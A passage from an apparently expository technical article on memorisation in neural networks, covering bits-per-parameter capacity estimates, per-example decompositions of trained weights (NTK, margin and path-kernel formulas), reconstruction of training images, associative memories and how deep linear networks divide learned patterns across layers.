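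Going from 45 facts to 49,920 raised the necessary width only from about 3.3 to 19. The best fit was

d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

where N is the number of facts. A statistical test rejected a straight line and a power law. The separation comes from the largest datasets, however, and with up to 6,240 facts the test could not rule out a power law. Since the number of parameters in the attention and MLP blocks grows with d², it grows only as the square of log N. If that were the whole model, the number of facts per parameter would rise without limit.

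But those blocks are a small part of the model. The embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, has a row of d parameters for each token, so it grows as more facts bring in more entities. The largest dataset had 16,640 entities, so each answer carried about 14 bits and the whole dataset about 700,000 bits. To store all of that, the 4,617 parameters in the attention and MLP blocks would have to hold about 152 bits each, which is impossible in a 16-bit or 32-bit format. Most of the information must be in the embedding table, which had about 316,000 parameters, or 99% of the total.

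Counting every parameter, Basareh and colleagues report between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest datasets, and the ratio shows signs of levelling off. These figures are close to what Allen-Zhu and Li found.

A fixed capacity per parameter is enough to explain why the required embedding width d grows with the logarithm of the number of entities n. Each new entity adds three facts of log₂ n bits each, and d parameters in the embedding table. If each parameter holds about 2.2 bits, d must be about 3 log₂(n)/2.2. For 16,640 entities this gives 19.1, and the measured width was 19.

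A second experiment separates the two explanations more directly. Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but went from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations. This shrank the embedding table's vocabulary by a factor of 48. The necessary width rose from 6 to 45 because the attention and MLP blocks had to grow to make up for the smaller table. Calculated from the published widths, the total was about 2.2 bits per parameter with one relation and 1.8 with 96. The same calculation gives between 1.9 and 2.4 bits per parameter for their experiment that added layers at a fixed width of 8.

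So the logarithmic law describes well how width grows when every new entity gets a new token. It isn't evidence that a language model with a fixed vocabulary could learn exponentially more facts by becoming slightly wider, which Basareh and colleagues acknowledge they did not test.

When only the learning rate and batch size were tuned, the necessary width grew roughly as N^0.75, and the models needed far more parameters than with full tuning. Fully tuned models also used regularities in the data. If each relation was symmetric, so that "A is a sibling of B" implied "B is a sibling of A", a narrower model could learn the same number of facts. This is expected if capacity limits bits rather than facts, because half of such facts follow from the other half.

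### How many facts fit into a given number of bits?

The number of facts also depends on how many mistakes are acceptable. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, treat memory for facts as a membership test. There is a vast set of plausible statements, of which a small random subset is true, and the model gives each statement a confidence score. They prove that the least memory needed for n facts is about

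n × KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) bits

where μ_K is the distribution of scores for true statements, μ_N is the distribution for false ones, and the minimum is over all pairs of distributions that meet the chosen error limits. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the discussion of noisy weights. Storing facts therefore costs memory to the extent that the model must score them differently from falsehoods.

Suppose a model accepts every true statement and wrongly accepts a fraction ε of the false ones. The divergence is then log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. An error rate of one in a thousand requires about 10 bits per fact, and one in a million requires about 20. Each halving of the error rate adds one bit per fact.

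Guo and Li show that under the usual logarithmic loss, the best strategy for a model that runs out of memory is to give high confidence to all the true statements and the same high confidence to some false ones, rather than to forget some facts or become less sure of all of them. The theorem assumes perfect training and facts with no pattern, so it can't account for every hallucination in a real model. Guo and Li also report the same tendency in small transformers trained on random strings and in pretrained language models that they fine-tuned on real book numbers.

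*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the undisclosed sizes of models from how many obscure facts they recall. If storing a fact takes a certain number of bits, a model that recalls more of them must have more parameters. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, mostly about facts that can't be worked out by reasoning, such as the year a minor institution opened.

In 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation. Newer models were not noticeably more accurate than older ones of the same size. This is evidence that size limits factual recall in full-scale models trained on natural text, not only in small ones trained on random data. But the method estimates a model's size from a fitted line, not from a measured number of bits per parameter,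 and an individual estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. It also underestimates the size of models that refuse to answer.

### What this would mean for a large model

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits

or 3.6 gigabytes. Divided evenly over the training data, this is about 0.002 bits per token. At 2 bits per parameter, it would be about 0.001.

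The figure of 28.8 billion bits is an extrapolation. The model is 400 times larger than the largest one in the capacity experiments, it learned from natural text, and it probably saw most passages far fewer times than those small models saw their random strings. Its true capacity could well be lower. Even if it were several times higher, the model could not contain anything close to a full copy of its training data. If each token carried two bits of information that could not be predicted from general knowledge of language, the corpus would contain 30 trillion bits of it, and the model would have room for about a thousandth. That same capacity also has to cover grammar, style and everything else the model has learned.

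Even with an average this small, a developer can use the capacity limit only to rule out that a model has memorised all its training data, not that it has memorised a particular page. The 33-bit telephone number from earlier would take up the capacity of about nine parameters, and the whole model could hold more than 800 million such numbers. In Allen-Zhu and Li's junk experiment, repetition and a simple marker made a large difference to which text the model retained, which shows how unevenly a model can divide its capacity.

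### The same capacity in different places

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is an average, so it need not describe any single parameter, as in the earlier example of a network whose two weights share one bit. It also gives little information about which parts of a network store the data.

Allen-Zhu and Li removed all the MLP blocks from their models, and after 1,000 exposures the remaining parameters still held about 2 bits each, so attention blocks can store facts without MLP blocks. They seem to store them more slowly, because after 100 exposures the models without MLP blocks held less than two-thirds as much per parameter as ordinary ones. Tan and colleagues found a similar difference with adapters of almost equal size. On the small model, adapters on the MLP blocks stored 3.06 bits per parameter and those on the attention blocks stored 2.03. On a pretrained model with half a billion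 parameters the gap was more than fourfold, although the attention adapters there were sensitive to the learning rate. These experiments show where a network can store data when researchers restrict it to certain parts, but a network that can use all its parameters may divide the data differently.

The two extreme models in Basareh and colleagues' second experiment each learned 9,216 facts. The model with 9,216 entities had 99% of its parameters in the embedding table, while the model with 96 entities had about three-quarters of its parameters in the attention and MLP blocks. Both held roughly 2 bits per parameter, so measuring capacity alone would not show that they stored their facts in different places.

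## In which models can each example's contribution be written down exactly?

Two models can hold the same number of bits but have learned them from entirely different examples. Tracing the bits to their sources would require a formula that splits the trained weights, or the predictions they produce, into one term per example. Several kinds of model have such a formula. Some require only the architecture, the starting weights and the dataset, while the most general formula requires a complete record of the training run.

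### Linear regression

A linear model predicts w · x, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. If the loss is half the squared error, each step of gradient descent adds this to the weights:

η(y₁ − w·x₁)x₁ + η(y₂ − w·x₂)x₂ + …

Here yᵢ is the correct answer for input xᵢ, and η is the step size. Each example pushes the weights along its own input, in proportion to its current error. If the weights start at zero, they are therefore always a weighted sum of the training inputs:

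w = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

The coefficient cᵢ is η times the sum of example i's errors over all the steps so far.

Suppose there are two examples, x₁ = (1, 0) with target 1 and x₂ = (1, 1) with target 0. The weights that fit both are (1, −1), and the only way to write them as a weighted sum of the two inputs is 2x₁ − x₂.

Subtracting the second example's term, −x₂, gives a different model from training without that example, so the term is not what the example did to the model. Training on the first example alone gives (1, 0), while subtracting −x₂ from the trained model gives (2, 0), which predicts 2 for the first example instead of 1.

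The two answers differ because each example's effect on the weights depends on the other example. At the start, the model correctly predicts 0 for x₂, so the second example has no effect. Training on the first example raises the first weight, which also raises the prediction for x₂. The second example's updates then lower the first weight, and further updates from the first example raise it again. The first example's coefficient of 2 includes these further updates. Without the first example, the second would never have changed the weights.

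The effects of removing each example don't add up to the weights either. Including x₂ changes the final weights by (0, −1), and including x₁ changes them by (1, −1). These changes sum to (1, −2), but the weights are (1, −1). An example's contribution to the weights is therefore different from how much the weights would change without it. Influence functions, which a later section covers, estimate that change.

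For linear regression, we can answer both without training anything. When the model can fit all the data, the coefficients solve one equation for each example:

(xᵢ·x₁)c₁ + (xᵢ·x₂)c₂ + … = yᵢ

In the example, the equations are c₁ + c₂ = 1 and c₁ + 2c₂ = 0, so c₁ = 2 and c₂ = −1. Deleting the second training example leaves only c₁ = 1. The formula predicts the weights and the result of deleting any example. *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (2022) proves that gradient descent from zero reaches the corresponding solution for any model that is linear in its parameters, if the steps are small enough. Such a model may first transform its inputs in complicated ways, as long as training doesn't change the transformation.

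The coefficients can grow in magnitude without limit when examples contradict each other. Suppose two examples have input 1, but their targets are 0 and 2. Training settles at w = 1, where the errors are −1 and +1. Each further step adds −η to the first coefficient and +η to the second, while the model stays the same. Natural text is full of such conflicts, because the same words can continue in many ways. Weight decay fixes this by making old contributions fade, but then the coefficients depend on the strength of the decay.

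### Wide networks whose weights barely move

A neural network is not linear in its parameters, but any smooth function is approximately linear over a short enough distance. If θ₀ is the list of starting parameters, the approximation is

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient here is the list of slopes of the network's output, not of the loss. When this approximation holds throughout training, the network is in the lazy regime. Training then works like linear regression, with the gradient for each example in place of its input:

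θ = θ₀ + c₁∇f(x₁; θ₀) + … + cₙ∇f(xₙ; θ₀)

The prediction for a new input x is therefore its starting value plus c₁K(x, x₁) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ), where

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

This function is called the neural tangent kernel. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and under this one, two inputs are similar if learning from one would change the prediction for the other. With squared error, the coefficients solve the same equations as before, except that K(xᵢ, xⱼ) replaces xᵢ·xⱼ, and the difference between the target and the starting prediction replaces the target.

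Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that this description becomes exact as the width of every hidden layer goes to infinity. They assumed a fully connected network with a smooth nonlinearity, random Gaussian starting weights and a factor of 1/√width in each layer. In this limit, the kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights, not on their particular random values. It also stays constant during training as long as the accumulated errors stay bounded, as they do for squared error.

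The kernel also makes it unusually clear where the data goes. It is a sum over parameters, so an example's effect on any prediction divides exactly into one share for each parameter. Jacot and colleagues note that the limiting kernel has one term for learning in the last layer and another for learning in the layers below it. As the network gets wider, the change in each hidden neuron's activation shrinks towards zero, but the combined change remains large enough to fit the data. A lazy network spreads each example over nearly all its parameters, and each parameter changes less as the network gets wider.

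The linear approximation becomes inaccurate when the parameters have to move further, as in the earlier toy network a × b × x. Suppose the network starts at a = 0.5 and b = 0.4 and has to learn to output 1 for the input 1. According to the linear approximation, it will fit this example at a = 1.28 and b = 1.38, but with those values the network outputs 1.76. When we train it with very small steps, it ends near a = 1.02 and b = 0.98. The two parameters have to move a long way to correct this error, whereas a network with millions of parameters can correct it by moving each one slightly.

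Whether a network is lazy depends on the scale of its output as well as its width. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate one with three. When they multiplied its output by 30, the weights hardly moved even though the loss fell. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions of the target network's three neurons. Researchers call this the rich regime, in which networks learn features, meaning their internal representations adapt to the data. Even an infinitely wide network can learn features if its last layer's output is scaled by 1/width instead of 1/√width.

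Given the architecture and the data, a theorist can use the lazy formula to calculate the coefficients, the final predictions and the expected error on new data before anyone trains the network. Jacot and colleagues found that wide networks behaved much like the infinite-width limit in experiments on points from a circle and on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

Large language models violate the formula's central assumption during pretraining, the main stage of training, because their internal representations change a great deal. Linearised networks can't change their representations, and they often seem to need more data than real networks do. Fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows, may be different, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that it is nearly linear. If so, the formula could divide the changes made by fine-tuning among the fine-tuning examples. But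 it would take the pretrained weights as its starting point, θ₀, so it would not explain what trillions of pretraining tokens contributed to them.

### Classifiers trained long after they make no mistakes

Another formula describes the end of training instead of the beginning. It applies to a classifier that labels each input x as +1 or −1 according to the sign of its output f(x). The usual loss for an example with correct label y is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y f(x))). This loss keeps falling as the output grows in the right direction but never reaches zero, so training continues to enlarge the weights even after the network has classified every example correctly.

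Lyu and Li (2019) analysed this late stage in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by α multiplies its output by α^L for some fixed L. The toy network a × b × x is homogeneous with L = 2, since doubling both parameters quadruples the output. ReLU networks are also homogeneous if they have no bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input) and no skip connections (which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output).

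For ReLU networks, the theorem assumes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It also assumes that the loss at some point becomes low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. The weights then grow without limit, but their direction approaches one that satisfies the first-order conditions for the following problem: find the smallest weights for which yᵢf(xᵢ; θ) is at least 1 for every example. After a suitable rescaling, the limiting weights obey

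θ = λ₁y₁∇f(x₁; θ) + … + λₙyₙ∇f(xₙ; θ)

Every λᵢ is zero or positive, and it can be positive only if yᵢf(xᵢ; θ) = 1. Examples with this value are on the margin, meaning the network classifies them less decisively than the rest.

An example can have a large effect early in training but no direct share in the final direction of the weights. Suppose a linear classifier is trained on three examples. The inputs (1, 0) and (3, 0) have the label +1, and (0, 1) has the label −1. The weights grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of (1, −1), which is (1, 0) minus (0, 1). With weights (1, −1), the input (3, 0) gets an output of 3, so it is not on the margin and its coefficient is zero. On the first step from zero, though, it changed the first weight three times as much as (1, 0) did. Its total contribution is finite, so its share of the growing weights shrinks to zero.

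In a linear classifier, removing an example that isn't on the margin doesn't change the limiting direction. This isn't guaranteed for deep networks. The old weights would still satisfy the conditions without that example, but there may be many solutions, and training on the smaller dataset could lead to a different one. Lyu and Li also note that gradient descent doesn't always find the solution with the largest margin.

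This formula can't predict the weights, because it uses the gradients at the final weights, which we know only after training. But someone who has the finished network and a list of possible training examples can test whether the formula holds without knowing anything about the training run.

### Recovering images from the weights

In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) treated the trained weights in the margin equation as known and the training images and their coefficients as unknown. An optimiser started from random noise and adjusted the unknowns to bring the weighted sum of gradients as close as possible to the weights. Penalties discouraged negative coefficients and impossible pixel values. The method doesn't require the exact number of training images, because surplus candidates can have coefficients of zero.

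Haim and colleagues first tested the method on 20 training points on a circle, and it recovered all 20 with some noise. They then trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 500 images each. One network distinguished odd from even handwritten digits, and the other distinguished animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network has about 4.1 million parameters, each of which supplies one equation. They used 1,000 candidate images, with about 3.1 million pixel values in total, so there were more equations than unknowns.

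The method recovered dozens of training images, slightly noisy but clearly recognisable. The images it reconstructed well were on the margin, as the theory implies. The method also worked on a network with bias terms in every hidden layer, which the theorem doesn't cover. Reconstruction became harder as the number of training images increased.

The method recovered these images by using all the network's weights together. Few of the images were stored in individual neurons. Each neuron in the first layer has one weight per pixel, so its weights can be displayed as a picture, and at most four of the 1,000 pictures resembled a training image.

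The conditions favoured the attack. The researchers trained on the full dataset for a million passes and started the first layer from unusually small weights, which improved the results. They also ran the reconstruction 100 times with different settings and picked the best images by comparing them with the real training set, which an attacker would not have.

The equation may also have more than one solution. In the linear example above, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produced the weights (1, −1). A single example (0.5, −0.5) with the label +1 would have produced the same weights. If the inputs are pixel values, which can't be negative, that example is ruled out, but the pair (2, 1) and (1, 2) with opposite labels also gives (1, −1). A deep network has many more equations, but Haim and colleagues say it is not entirely clear why their method finds the real images. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025)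 re-examines the attack and deliberately leaves out prior knowledge such as the range of pixel values.

*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extends the method to classifiers with more than two classes, other losses and training with weight decay. Weight decay makes the mathematics much more general. Suppose the penalty is μ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, and training reaches a point where the total gradient is zero. The penalty's gradient, μθ, must then cancel the gradient of the loss, so

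θ = −(1/μ) × (∇ℓ₁(θ) + … + ∇ℓₙ(θ))

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. This holds for any differentiable network, homogeneous or not, and every example with a nonzero gradient has a share. A language model could satisfy it in principle, but developers stop training long before the total gradient reaches zero. Many also use a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, which changes the equation.

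Language models break the margin theorem's assumptions more thoroughly. Transformers have skip connections, which violate one assumption, and the theorem also requires the network to predict every training example correctly, which is impossible when the same text continues in two different ways. Training also approaches the limit extremely slowly. In a homogeneous network with three layers, the total size of the weights grows roughly as the cube root of the logarithm of the training time, so doubling that size means raising the training time to about the eighth power. *ImpMIA* (2025) reports that reconstruction attacks of this kind have worked only with datasets of up to a few thousand examples, and mostly with simple networks. It applies the same equation to the easier task of deciding which examples from a pool of candidates were in the training set.

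### Any network with a complete training record

The most general formula follows a prediction through the whole of training. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, assumes gradient flow and a network whose output is a differentiable function of its parameters. By the chain rule, the prediction for an input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −[ℓ′₁(t)Kₜ(x, x₁) + … + ℓ′ₙ(t)Kₜ(x, xₙ)]

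Here ℓ′ᵢ(t) is the slope of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output for that example. Kₜ is the tangent kernel again, but calculated from the parameters at time t instead of the starting parameters. Adding up these changes over the whole run gives

final f(x) = initial f(x) − Σᵢ ∫ ℓ′ᵢ(t)Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

The formula has one term for each training example, whatever the architecture. The network doesn't have to be wide, homogeneous or fully trained. The formula also covers training on small batches if we count an example only when it is in the batch. Domingos thinks a similar result probably holds for other variants of gradient descent, but leaves the proof open.

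In the toy network, the kernel for the input 1 with itself is a² + b². It rises from 0.41 at the start of training to about 2.0 at the end, so the same error changes the prediction nearly five times as fast at the end. The lazy formula leaves out this change because it keeps the kernel at 0.41.

Real training takes steps of finite size, so the division among examples is no longer exact. The earlier batch of two examples moved a from 0.5 to 0.58 and b from 0.4 to 0.5, which raised the prediction for the input 1 from 0.20 to 0.29. Of this 0.090 increase, the kernel formula assigns about 0.033 to the first example and 0.049 to the second. The remaining 0.008 comes from multiplying the change in a by the change in b. Nearly half of that remainder comes from multiplying one example's change to a by the other example's change to b, so it can't be assigned to either example alone.

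These leftovers shrink quickly as the steps get smaller, and Domingos argues that the learning rates used in practice are usually small enough. His claim is doubtful for networks that train near the curvature threshold of 2/η described earlier, where gradient descent oscillates but gradient flow would not.

Domingos also draws a stronger conclusion from the formula, that deep networks are approximately equivalent to kernel machines, which store training examples and predict by comparing each new input with them. A kernel machine's prediction is b + Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ), where the aᵢ and b are fixed numbers. To put the result for deep networks in this form, Domingos uses the path kernel, which is the tangent kernel added up over the training run, as K and a weighted average of the loss slopes as aᵢ. He describes a kernel machine as a method that "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for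 prediction", and takes the equivalence as a reason to doubt that deep learning works by discovering new representations.

But the coefficients aᵢ depend on the new input x, as Domingos acknowledges, so they aren't fixed as they are in an ordinary kernel machine. The path kernel also depends on the training data, because the data determines the path. If a network learns useful features, its tangent kernel changes during training and the path kernel includes that change. The formula holds whether or not a network learns features, so it can't be evidence against feature learning.

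When used to trace data, the formula splits the trained model's output into contributions from each example, but it doesn't predict anything. Calculating the terms requires the parameters at every moment of training, and anyone who has those can run the final model. The formula also doesn't give the effect of removing an example, because removal would change the training path and therefore every other term. For linear regression, the path kernel is proportional to the ordinary product x·x′, and the formula again gives the sum 2x₁ − x₂, where an example's term still differs from the effect of deleting it.

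### Matrices that store pairs

There is a model in which an example's term is exactly the effect of removing it. An associative memory returns a stored answer when given the matching cue, and the simplest one is a matrix. Represent each cue by a vector uᵢ and each answer by a vector vᵢ, then add up the outer products:

W = v₁u₁ᵀ + v₂u₂ᵀ + … + vₙuₙᵀ

The outer product vuᵀ is a table whose entry in row r and column s is the r-th entry of v times the s-th entry of u. To recall an answer, multiply the matrix by its cue:

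Wu₁ = (u₁·u₁)v₁ + (u₂·u₁)v₂ + … + (uₙ·u₁)vₙ

If the cues have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, every term after the first is zero and the result is exactly v₁. Otherwise, each of the other answers is added to the result in proportion to its cue's overlap with u₁.

For example, a matrix can store the answer (1, 0) under the cue (1, 0), and the answer (0, 1) under the cue (0.6, 0.8). The first cue then returns (1, 0.6), which is the right answer plus 0.6 times the wrong one. A system that picks the answer with the highest score still gets it right. Subtracting the second outer product leaves exactly the matrix built from the first pair alone, because the storage rule doesn't correct for retrieval errors and so no pair's term depends on any other pair.

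The Hopfield network, a classic 1982 model of memory, uses the same principle to store patterns of N values, each +1 or −1. Its simplest learning rule sets the weight between units i and j to 1/N times the sum of ξᵢξⱼ over all patterns, where ξᵢ is the pattern's value at unit i (Thériault, 2025, *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*). Given a distorted pattern, the network usually settles on a stored one or a mixture of several. Once the number of patterns exceeds a threshold proportional to N, it typically no longer settles on anything meaningful. Each random pattern has N bits and the network has about N²/2 weights, so this threshold is a limit on the number of bits per weight.

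A matrix of outer products also has such a limit. If the cues and answers are random vectors of length 1 with d entries, the interference in the score of any one wrong answer is typically about √n/d for n pairs. With n possible answers, the highest wrong score is about √(2 ln n) times as large. Recall starts to fail when this reaches 1, the score of the right answer, which gives

n ≈ d²/(2 ln n)

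For d = 1,000, the matrix has a million parameters and can hold roughly 46,000 pairs. Each answer carries about 15.5 bits, so the matrix holds about 0.7 bits per parameter. The trained language models in the previous section mostly held between 2 and 4. Gradient descent can store more pairs than the simple sum because it corrects errors, but the correction again makes each example's term depend on all the others.

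Every weight matrix in a neural network accumulates outer products when it trains by plain gradient descent. For one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix is the outer product of an error signal and the matrix's input, where the error signal is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, therefore describe training as building an associative memory that maps each layer's inputs to their local errors.

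For a large language model, this sum is the full record of updates from the first section, arranged by matrix. It is exact under plain gradient descent, but under Adam the update is usually not a sum of one outer product per token. Even when the sum is exact, the model may no longer recall every pair. The vectors that represent a name may change during training, so the later vectors may not retrieve an association stored with the earlier ones.

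Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, use associative memories to prove that a transformer with one attention layer followed by an MLP block can store facts in either part. In their synthetic factual recall task, the transformer can answer every question correctly if the number of either its attention parameters or its MLP parameters matches the number of facts, up to logarithmic factors.

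This fits with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, in which models without MLP blocks still stored facts. It also explains capacity better than a fitted curve does, because it derives the dependence on the number of parameters from a mechanism. But unlike in the synthetic task, facts in real text vary in frequency and wording, names can span several tokens, and related names have similar vectors, which increases interference. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) addresses the case in which the vectors overlap.

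The theorem also shows only that suitable parameters exist. Either the attention parameters or the MLP parameters can be sufficient, so the theorem doesn't predict which of them a trained model will use for a particular fact.

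## How is what a network learns divided among its layers?

Attention and MLP blocks can each store the same facts, so knowing the facts isn't enough to predict where training will store them. For networks without nonlinearities, theorists can derive how training divides a learned pattern between the layers. In these networks, the data determine the function that the layers compute together, and how that function is divided among them depends on the starting weights.

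### A quantity that training preserves

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another:

f(x) = W_L … W₂W₁x

A single matrix equal to the product of all L layers would compute the same function, but it would train differently because each layer's gradient in the layered network depends on the weights of all the others.

The toy network a × b × x is the smallest example. With very small steps, a changes at a rate proportional to b, and b changes at a rate proportional to a, with the same factor. So a times its rate of change always equals b times its rate of change, which keeps a² − b² constant at its starting value of 0.5² − 0.4² = 0.09. Once the network has learned to output 1 for the input 1, a × b must be 1. The only positive values that also keep the difference at 0.09 are about 1.02 for a and 0.98 for b, the values training reached earlier. Larger steps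 preserve the difference only approximately. The single step of size 0.1 in the earlier example lowered it from 0.09 to 0.0894.

The same argument works for matrices. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product W₂W₁. Under gradient flow, the two layers change at the rates

dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀG and dW₂/dt = −GW₁ᵀ

Multiplying the first equation by W₁ᵀ on the right and the second by W₂ᵀ on the left gives −W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ in both cases. Adding each result to its own transpose gives the rate of change of W₁W₁ᵀ from the first equation and of W₂ᵀW₂ from the second. The two rates are equal, so the difference between these matrices never changes. In a deeper network, the other layers contribute the same factors to both sides, so for any neighbouring layers

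WₗWₗᵀ − Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ = constant

The first term contains the dot products of the incoming weights of the neurons between the two layers, and the second contains those of their outgoing weights. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove that the law holds for any differentiable loss, even if the network has nonlinearities elsewhere, as long as there is none between these two layers. It also holds for any dataset, so the data can't change the difference.

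### Equal shares from a balanced start

Any matrix is a sum of patterns, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called a singular value. For each pattern, the matrix takes the part of its input that lies along the input direction, multiplies it by the strength, and outputs the result along the output direction.

Suppose the starting weights are balanced, meaning that the conserved difference is zero for every pair of neighbouring layers. It then stays zero throughout training. *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (2018) proves that in this case all the layers have the same strengths, and that the output directions of each layer line up with the input directions of the next. A pattern therefore passes through the network without mixing with other patterns, and every layer multiplies it by the same amount. If a pattern has strength s in the whole network, it has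 strength s^(1/L) in each of the L layers. For example, a pattern of strength 16 in a four-layer network has strength 2 in each layer, because 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16.

Layers that start unbalanced end up with unequal shares. If a two-layer network starts with a² − b² = 60 and learns the same pattern, its layers end with strengths of 8 and 2 instead of 4 and 4. Weight decay removes this dependence on the start because it shrinks a² − b² exponentially.

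The layers contain different information about the data, even though the pattern is equally strong in each. Only the first layer contains the input direction that the pattern responds to, and only the last contains the direction of the answer. A middle layer connects one hidden direction to another, and both depend on the starting weights. Someone who examined only a middle layer could tell that the network had learned something of strength 16, but not what it was.

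Researchers disagree about how well ordinary networks satisfy the balance condition. Du and colleagues write that common ways of choosing the starting weights give only small differences between layers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that there is no reason to expect standard networks to be balanced under practical starting conditions. Both can be right, because Du and colleagues compare the total sizes of the layers, whereas the equal-shares result requires the matrices W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ to match. In two random layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, where each weight has variance 1/1,000, the squared weights add up to about 1,000 per layer, and the totals typically differ by only about 2. But the difference between the two matrices is about as large as either matrix. Starting with much smaller weights makes this difference negligible compared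 with what the network later learns.

### Why stronger patterns come first

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out when a deep linear network learns each pattern in its training data. They assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The dataset then affects learning only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs, and the network has to learn the strength of each pattern in that matrix. They also chose starting weights for which the patterns don't interact.

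With two equally strong layers, a pattern's current strength u grows at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ

where s is its strength in the data and τ is one divided by the step size. The factor s − u is what remains to be learned. The factor u appears because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the strength of the other layer, so a pattern that both layers barely represent grows slowly at first. While u is small, it grows roughly as e^(2st/τ), and a larger s gives faster exponential growth. The time needed to learn a pattern is therefore roughly proportional to 1/s.

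For example, suppose two patterns have strengths 4 and 1 in the data and both start at 0.001 in the network. The stronger one reaches half its final strength at about 1.04τ and the weaker one at about 3.45τ. At 1.04τ, the weaker pattern is still below 1% of its final strength, so if training stopped then, it would be almost completely absent from both layers.

A narrow hidden layer can permanently prevent a network from learning weak patterns. Saxe and colleagues show that if the layer has only ten neurons and the data contain more than ten patterns, the network ends up with the ten strongest.

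Extra layers make the order stricter. With L layers of equal strength, the growth rate becomes Lu^(2−2/L)(s − u)/τ. If two patterns have the same amount left to learn, but one has reached strength 1 and the other 0.01, the first grows 100 times as fast in a two-layer network and 1,000 times as fast in a four-layer one. In a one-layer network, they grow equally fast. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) reported this effect in models trained to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. Deeper models ended with a wider gap between a few large strengths and many small ones.

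Saxe and colleagues compared their formula's predictions with how a tanh network learned. The task had 32 inputs, each paired with 1,000 features. A branching process generated the features, so some similarities covered many inputs and others only a few. The network learned the patterns at roughly the predicted times, but they warn that this agreement probably depends on the task. A tanh network is nearly linear when its weights are small, so the formula should become less accurate as the weights grow.

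### What survives in nonlinear networks

ReLU networks obey a weaker law, which follows from the rescaling symmetry described earlier. Because rescaling a neuron doesn't change the loss, the gradient has no component in the direction of this change, and gradient flow never moves the weights along it. Du and colleagues prove that, as a result,

(sum of squared incoming weights) − (sum of squared outgoing weights) = constant

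for every hidden neuron. Adding this up over a layer shows that the difference in total squared weight between neighbouring layers is also constant. Convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at many positions in an image, obey the law for whole layers. However, the dot products between different neurons' weights no longer have to match, so the proof that each layer has an equal share of every pattern doesn't carry over.

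According to Simon and colleagues, other symmetries produce similar laws, including one for the query and key matrices that attention uses to compare tokens. Training on small batches breaks these laws slightly, in predictable ways. The laws restrict the sizes of the weights but do not determine what the network has learned.

The *neural feature ansatz* relates the first layer to the learned function more directly. It states that after training,

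W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ average over the data of ∇ₓf ∇ₓfᵀ

where ∇ₓf is the list of slopes of the output with respect to the input. The left side measures how strongly the first layer responds to each direction in the input, and the right side measures how much the final output depends on that direction. If the output depends on the centre of an image and hardly on the corners, the first layer should have large weights for the centre and small ones for the corners. A more general version raises the right side to some power. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) also states the ansatz for deeper layers, using slopes with respect to the layer's own input.

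*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) reports correlations above 0.97 between the two sides for the first layer, across various classification tasks. The correlations were higher in networks whose weights started near zero, where researchers expect more feature learning.

In a balanced linear network, the ansatz follows from the layers' equal shares. For the pattern of strength 16 in four layers, each layer has strength 2, so the left side is 2² = 4. The right side is 16² = 256, and 4 is 256 to the power ¼. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves that the power is 1/L for L layers. It also proves that, with weight decay, the relation eventually holds even if the network starts unbalanced.

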